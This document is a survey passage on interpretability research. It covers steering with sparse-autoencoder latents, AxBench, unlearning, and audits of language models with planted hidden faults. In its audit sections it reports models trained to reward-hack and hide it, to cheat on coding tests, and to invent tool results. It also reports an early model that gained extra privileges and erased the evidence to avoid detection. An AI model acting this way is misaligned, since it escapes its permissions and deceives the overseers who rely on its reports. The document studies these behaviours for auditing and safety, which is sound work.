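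The DeepMind team judged that autoencoders and closely related methods were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and "plausibly" never would, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and checking datasets, and did not say that others should stop working on them. It made no confident claim about future designs because it found it very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and it saw Matryoshka autoencoders as a hopeful sign. It recommended putting much less effort into the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more into why autoencoders fall short on practical tasks. The team planned to study how models change during training, models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to autoencoders if their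 main problems became tractable.

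## AxBench and the dispute over steering

Detection only requires reading a model's activations, while steering alters them as the model runs to change its output. Steering can therefore show whether a latent's direction influences what the model does. It also did more than detection to make sparse autoencoders known to the public.

### Turning one latent up

To steer with a latent, a researcher runs the model up to the layer that the autoencoder covers, takes the activation x and computes its latents and its reconstruction x̂. The researcher keeps the reconstruction error x − x̂ and sets one latent to a chosen value α, which is known as clamping. The researcher then rebuilds the activation from the altered latents, adds the error back and lets the model run on. The reconstruction is a sum of directions, so the unchanged terms cancel and the model continues from

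x + (α − z) d,

where z is the latent's original activity and d is its direction. If the latent was at 2 and the researcher clamps it to 50, the activation moves 48 units along d. Without the error term, the model would have to continue from an imperfect copy of its own activation, and the researcher could not separate that damage from the effect of the latent. A simpler variant skips the clamp and adds a fixed multiple of d.

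In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. When Willison (2024) asked the model to suggest names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The demonstration raised hopes that researchers could control a model without retraining it or collecting labelled examples of a concept. But it involved a single latent and had no baseline. A prompt can also get a chatbot to talk about a bridge, so the practical question was whether steering with latents worked better than easier methods.

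### How AxBench scores a method

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AxBench* to answer that question. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions of latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

AxBench separately tests whether a method can detect a concept and whether it can make the model produce that concept. For each concept, AxBench provides 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test uses about 72 other examples, including some that contain a related word used in a different sense. Detection is scored by AUROC, as in DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests.

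In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while the researchers steer it towards the concept at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0, as does one that repeats the word "bridge" over and over. Wu and colleagues needed a strict score because stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to compute the score.

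### Prompting first, autoencoders far behind

In the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling the model to bring in the concept, and this prompt goes before the instruction. LoRA and LoReFT finetune a small number of extra weights on examples containing the concept. Difference-in-means computes a direction as the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns one direction for each concept by training it to detect and steer at the same time.

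The table gives averages over the four layers. The last column shows how often a method steered better than the autoencoder's labelled latent, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against the labelled latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
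| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Autoencoder, labelled latent | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

A method would average about 0.165 on steering if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Prompting averaged about 1.07 on the larger model and about 0.71 on the smaller one.

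The gap between the autoencoders and difference-in-means was smaller. At layer 31 of the larger model, the autoencoders scored 0.140 and difference-in-means scored 0.158, winning on only 52% of concepts. The autoencoders also steered better than several supervised methods, including the linear probe, even though the probe was among the best at detecting concepts. The direction that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it evidently does not always make the model produce the concept.

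Wu and colleagues steered by adding the latent's direction, whereas Anthropic had clamped the latent. Using addition did not put the autoencoders at a disadvantage, because clamping averaged only 0.088 when Wu and colleagues tested it separately.

The detection results are less reliable than the steering results. GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples that contained the concept, but Gemma wrote most of the examples without it. A supervised method could therefore have partly learned to tell the two models' text apart, much as DeepMind's classifier could have relied on question marks. The labelled latent could not have learned this cue. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models.

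### Poor latents or poor labels

Wu and colleagues thought the automated labels were partly to blame, because they tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Their detection results support this. When they used the training examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the latent with the matching label was often not the best one available. But choosing latents by what activates them, even with labelled examples, did not improve the steering score.

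Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explained this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by distinguishing latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that influence the output. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes, which they find by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for every possible token. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

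The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience," turn the latent up strongly and look at which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token. If that token has rank r among V possible tokens and probability p, they compute

(1 − r/V) p,

and subtract the same quantity without the intervention. V is very large, so for a token near the top the score is close to its probability.

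One latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost 0. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, whose list contained forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, and few latents scored high on both. A method that picks latents by their activations will therefore often pick one that is active on the concept but cannot make the model produce it.

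Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Without the filter, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387. The filter raised the scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, and the rest of the improvement came from other differences between the two experiments.

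Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. They also changed the order of the arithmetic, averaging each rating over the five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 because it ignores the instruction, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2 because it leaves out the concept. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

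This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that filtered latents are comparable to supervised methods, since they took the supervised scores from AxBench. The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail it, while the supervised averages include every concept. In a sample from every layer, even a much looser cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. However, the comparison within their own experiment is sound and shows that the output score helps find latents that steer well.

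### Labels from forum posts

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automated labels and also chose the latents differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, which their writers had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They predicted that a post had a given tag when the share of its tokens on which a latent was active exceeded a threshold. They scored the match between latent and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They ignored tags with too few posts, dropped latents with a very low output score and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

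They then steered two layers of Gemma 2 9B by clamping, with 20 instructions for each pair, and tuned the strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the steering scores came close to the LoRA results that Wu and colleagues had reported for this model, about 0.6, but prompting still did better.

Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering strength independently for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen believed AxBench had used one strength for all latents, so they presented their separate tuning as a change. When they tested 100 random latents with the Neuronpedia labels, their results were largely consistent with AxBench's. The tuning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

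Other comparisons suggest that both the latents and their labels contributed to the poor steering results. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected still steered better than random ones when given back their old Neuronpedia labels, even without the filter on output score. Many of the latents in AxBench were therefore poor choices for steering. The new labels also helped, mostly closing the gap between steering and prompting on the rating for including the concept, which the old labels did not do.

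The comparison with LoRA is weak because Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, since forum tags are simpler than many automated descriptions and prompting scored higher on the tags. The 50 best pairs from a forum show that an autoencoder contains some latents that steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope autoencoders.

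They found that the judge made errors that lowered the latents' scores. In one case, steering with the latent for "cavalry" brought a horse into an answer about a chicken, but the judge scored the answer 0 on whether it included the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o mini on some questions, but the trial showed no clear bias towards any method.

### What labelled data gives up

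A main attraction of autoencoders was that they find concepts without labels. Someone who has labelled posts about baseball can also use them to train a direction for baseball directly, as difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 do. Wu and colleagues estimate that the 144 examples they use for each concept cost less than one cent. An autoencoder would then need to offer something that a directly trained direction doesn't. Neither reply compared latents with such directions on the same concepts using the same judge.

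Labelling latents with forum posts still has some advantages, because users have already tagged the posts and one collection can label many latents. But like a probe, it is limited to concepts that someone has already labelled. Arad and colleagues' filter avoids this limit because it needs no examples of the concept, only a short run of the model for each latent.

Labelled examples also don't guarantee a good choice of latents. A common practice is to rank latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour and steer with the highest-ranked ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, this did not give the best steering. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that feature splitting had spread the concept over several latents.

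Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering with latents in commercial products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think prompting is hard to match, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions. They consider steering useful in research for checking labels. A label might fit a latent only because of a peculiarity of the dataset, as in the BERT illusion, but if turning up a latent labeled "baseball" makes the model talk about baseball, the label is probably right.

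### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Steering scores also let researchers test whether autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability with SAEBench and averaged the AxBench steering scores of 100 of its latents.

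To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. For every pair of autoencoders, the researchers check whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs).

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Wang, Hu and colleagues ranked autoencoders by interpretability and by steering performance, and obtained a tau of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable autoencoder therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

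The correlation between interpretability score and steering was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It weakened as L0 rose, and the tau of −0.22 at an L0 of 520 could easily be due to chance. The interpretability score therefore predicts steering only weakly overall, but better for autoencoders with few active latents.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also proposed a new way to select latents, based on how much turning each one up changes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The table gives the average steering scores.

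| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Arad and colleagues' headline figure is an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.52% probably comes from averaging the percentages of individual autoencoders. They also tried several subsets of latents for each autoencoder and kept whichever steered best, which tends to inflate the gains. Even so, both kinds of selection improved steering on all three models, which supports their argument that a latent's effect on the output is a better guide than its activations when choosing latents for steering.

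After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.069, and Wang, Hu and colleagues concluded that interpretability is irrelevant to steering, or even harmful, among the most useful latents. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection, so their calculation doesn't show this. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25. The second has the larger percentage gain (150% against 100%), but the first steers better. If the first is also more interpretable, interpretability would correlate negatively with the gain and positively with the final score.

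### Removing knowledge

Researchers have also turned latents down to remove dangerous knowledge, as in SAEBench's unlearning test. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on two small Gemma models with questions about hazardous biology. Setting a latent for evolution and natural selection to 0 had no noticeable effect on the model's answer to a related question, but clamping it to about −20 whenever it was active made the model choose a wrong answer with near certainty. Clamping 10 to 20 latents at once removed much of the tested knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. This method damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU, a finetuning method for the same purpose, but damaged its prediction of ordinary web text less.

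Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. Whenever the biology latents were active, they pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents instead. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. On the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well as the biology latents' own. The biology latents may have served only to detect the topic on that model, and a large push in almost any direction may have been enough to spoil the answer.

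## Audits of models with unknown faults

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only a fault that somebody has already named. Someone who has to approve a model before release may not know what fault to look for, and McGrath and Marks thought sparse autoencoders would be most useful in that situation. To test this, researchers plant a fault in a language model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-ray classifiers.

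### The hidden-objective audit

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. A chatbot can learn to give answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not want, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

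The audit also inspired a way of planting faults that Sheshadri and colleagues later used. The method is to finetune a model on fictional documents that describe a behaviour, instead of on examples of it. In one sample storyline, an Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry favour things users dislike, and people share jokes about AI-written recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong.

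Three of four teams caught a model trained to hide its aims, but this result doesn't show which tool made the difference. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists questioning the model, analysing data and using autoencoders as the methods in audits of this kind. Human teams cannot repeat an audit with a different tool once they know the answer, so in 2025 a group that included Bricken and Marks replaced them with AI agents.

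Later work on the same model suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents its agents' ability to find the cause of the misbehaviour without access to that data as an advance on earlier work. Marks and colleagues had also introduced a technique that requires no access to the network's activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

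### Comparing a model before and after training

OpenAI researchers used an autoencoder to investigate a fault of unknown cause. Betley and colleagues had found that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by finetuning models on wrong advice about subjects such as health and law. After finetuning on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

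They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using ordinary text from the model's original training. Then they ran 44 test questions through the model before and after finetuning and computed for each latent i

Δ_i = (average activity of i after finetuning) − (average activity of i before).

They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Ten latents stood out because turning them up made the original model malicious and turning them down made the finetuned models less so. These effects in both directions are stronger evidence than the increase in activity alone.

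The most effective latent was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others concerned sarcasm and satire. This suggested that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. Separately, some models that reason in writing before they answer referred to themselves as having a "bad boy" persona after being trained to give bad answers, which supports this explanation.

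The latent also worked as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, a level at which their behavioural test detected no malicious answers. The test began to detect them at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the team already knew which of 2.1 million latents to watch. Someone who had never seen a misaligned model would have had to identify the right one among all those that changed.

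Wang and colleagues pointed out that their audit was fairly easy. They knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out and a grader that recognised it, and were looking at a short, narrow episode of training. To see how much the audit depended on the questions, they ranked the latents again using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. They still needed a way to measure the misbehaviour to find out which of the 100 caused it.

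In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four other models, all open, and found similar latents. Steering an aligned model with just one of these latents made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to the latents and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, as the persona explanation predicts.

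It is less clear that the discovery required an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues said that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods for finding directions, but they were describing their experience and gave no measured comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. Comparing activations directly could therefore probably have found such a direction too, though researchers would still have had to work out what it meant. With the autoencoder, they could interpret latents by reading the texts that activated them.

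### Known and unknown concepts

The persona result fits the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. They classify the concept as an input in the disappointing experiments on probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept and then detects, adds or removes it. In the successful experiments the concept is the output, as when someone asks what makes people click on a headline.

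Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to strong baselines, since a probe has access to all the information in the activation and chatbots follow prompts well. But an autoencoder, unlike a probe or a prompt, produces a list of candidates to search.

They also argue that faulty latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and check whether the pattern holds, without using the latent again. A latent that misses half the protest headlines would make a poor monitor, but it may still lead to the right hypothesis.

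The position paper's best evidence comes from a comparison with simpler methods. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses passed more statistical tests than those from several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, grouping words into topics, and selecting entries of the original representation without an autoencoder. People also rated the autoencoder's hypotheses as more helpful. Movva is one of the two lead researchers on the position paper, so this is not independent support.

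The argument is weaker for safety audits than for social science. Checking a hypothesis drawn from a latent can show that the hypothesis is false, but it can't reveal a concept for which the autoencoder has no latent. A sociologist who finds three of five possible good hypotheses has still made progress, but an auditor who finds three faults and misses the dangerous one may approve the model. An audit tests the claim better than the dataset faults that autoencoders helped to expose, because the auditor doesn't know the fault but the benchmark's designers do.

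### What helped on 56 altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues built such a test, AuditBench, from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with fictional documents, and they used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess.

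The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best tools each had an auxiliary model write many varied prompts, and returned all of the audited model's answers. With these tools, the agent found the behaviour 58.0% of the time when the prompts were plain text for the audited model to continue, 53.2% when that model had to write the user's message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of its answer. None of the three tools uses the audited model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

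Five tools, including the autoencoder, used activations. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The autoencoder did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two prompting tools, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

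In another case, the agent had the relevant latent but did not know how to use it. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder's output included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An auditor with a list of active latents still has to think of the right hypothesis.

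AuditBench did not test autoencoders under the most favourable conditions. The tool showed the agent latents from a fixed set of 50 prompts, filtered by a language model. It did not compare the altered model with the original, as OpenAI's team did to find the persona latents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after finetuning identified the subject of the finetuning much more accurately than one that relied on prompting. But short, narrow finetuning may leave unusually clear traces, and a concerning behaviour that develops gradually over a long training run might not.

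### Replacing the dictionary with English

By 2026 Anthropic was using a different tool to audit its own models. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keeps the idea of rebuilding an activation but replaces the latents with a written description. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor R, reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

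‖h − R(V(h))‖².

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that nobody has to label latents afterwards, because the code is itself English text. The formula does not require that text to make sense to a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies of the model on summaries written by Claude. This gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, which further training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

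During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The researchers knew about this behaviour but not its cause. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they confirmed the cause by inspecting the data. The descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its answer.

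*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes these tools as common in audits before release and gives further examples from Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

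Researchers still use sparse autoencoders alongside other methods. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a version that averages over a whole conversation turn, and *Reference Feature Atlases* uses sparse latents to compare a panel of models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method a complement to existing techniques, and found that their agents did better than baselines on the model from the hidden-objective audit.

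### Good reconstructions and doubtful descriptions

The new method's training again rewards reconstruction, which brings back an old difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so the researchers look for repeated themes. They also tested the description of a half-finished poem by changing its references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, then steering with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The poem's rhyme changed about half the time.

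Bazzani and Mossing measured how auditing ability develops during training, using the open model Qwen3-8B. All their scores rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but some auditing scores stayed flat, and the scores for recognising a passage's historical period and naming the technique behind a mathematical answer fell. They note that a verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text verbatim, which would tell an auditor nothing new.

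*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a similar system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can identify an activation without saying much about it. The paper also reports that when a system started training from implausible descriptions, only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the usual system. Much of the output's apparent plausibility therefore seems to come from the starting text.

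The descriptions nevertheless contain information that is hard to get by asking. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's native language or the age of a text from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred both much more accurately from the text, so the advantage may shrink as models improve. In another experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen office tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", though the results varied greatly between training runs.

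Comparing activations from before and after finetuning also seems to help. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a word secret. In most cases, descriptions of how finetuning had changed each model's activations revealed the word.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict a model's ordinary behaviour. A predictor had to say whether a given edit to a prompt would change what the model did. Three such tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising their settings. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped on models with planted faults. The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the concept in the prompt and the behaviour,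 but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### Useful tasks or full understanding

Researchers have drawn different lessons from such results about how to judge interpretability. After deprioritising sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed in late 2025 that researchers choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measure progress on proxy tasks. The team recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. It also allowed for curiosity-driven work, provided that researchers set a time limit and then test their findings on a task.

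The best reason for this approach is that a task can show when a method isn't working. AuditBench could show that many varied prompts beat an autoencoder because there was a right answer and the prompting tools were tested on the same models. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer saw a way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking, and that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. If he is right, researchers who wait for full understanding will have little to offer when developers decide whether to release a model.

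In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders, argues that researchers should still try to understand fully how networks work. He cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. One of his main reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. The Russian answers are a small example, since an account of why they occurred led to the faulty data, whereas a test could only have counted them.

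Other critics ask whether tasks with near-term results can lead to what safety requires. A forum post, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, argues that ambitious interpretability might one day provide guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks whether pragmatic interpretability can do more than strengthen existing strategies. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging the field's tools by a chosen downstream metric. It describes basic research as a long-term bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance.

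The failure on ordinary prompts supports the critics, because a method that does well on planted faults may succeed because of how researchers planted them. But researchers discovered this failure by running a second task. Gao, on the ambitious side, also needs a way to tell whether the field is getting closer to full understanding. Researchers can measure a circuit's simplicity and faithfulness, but they could improve both on small, convenient examples without getting closer to explaining a whole model.
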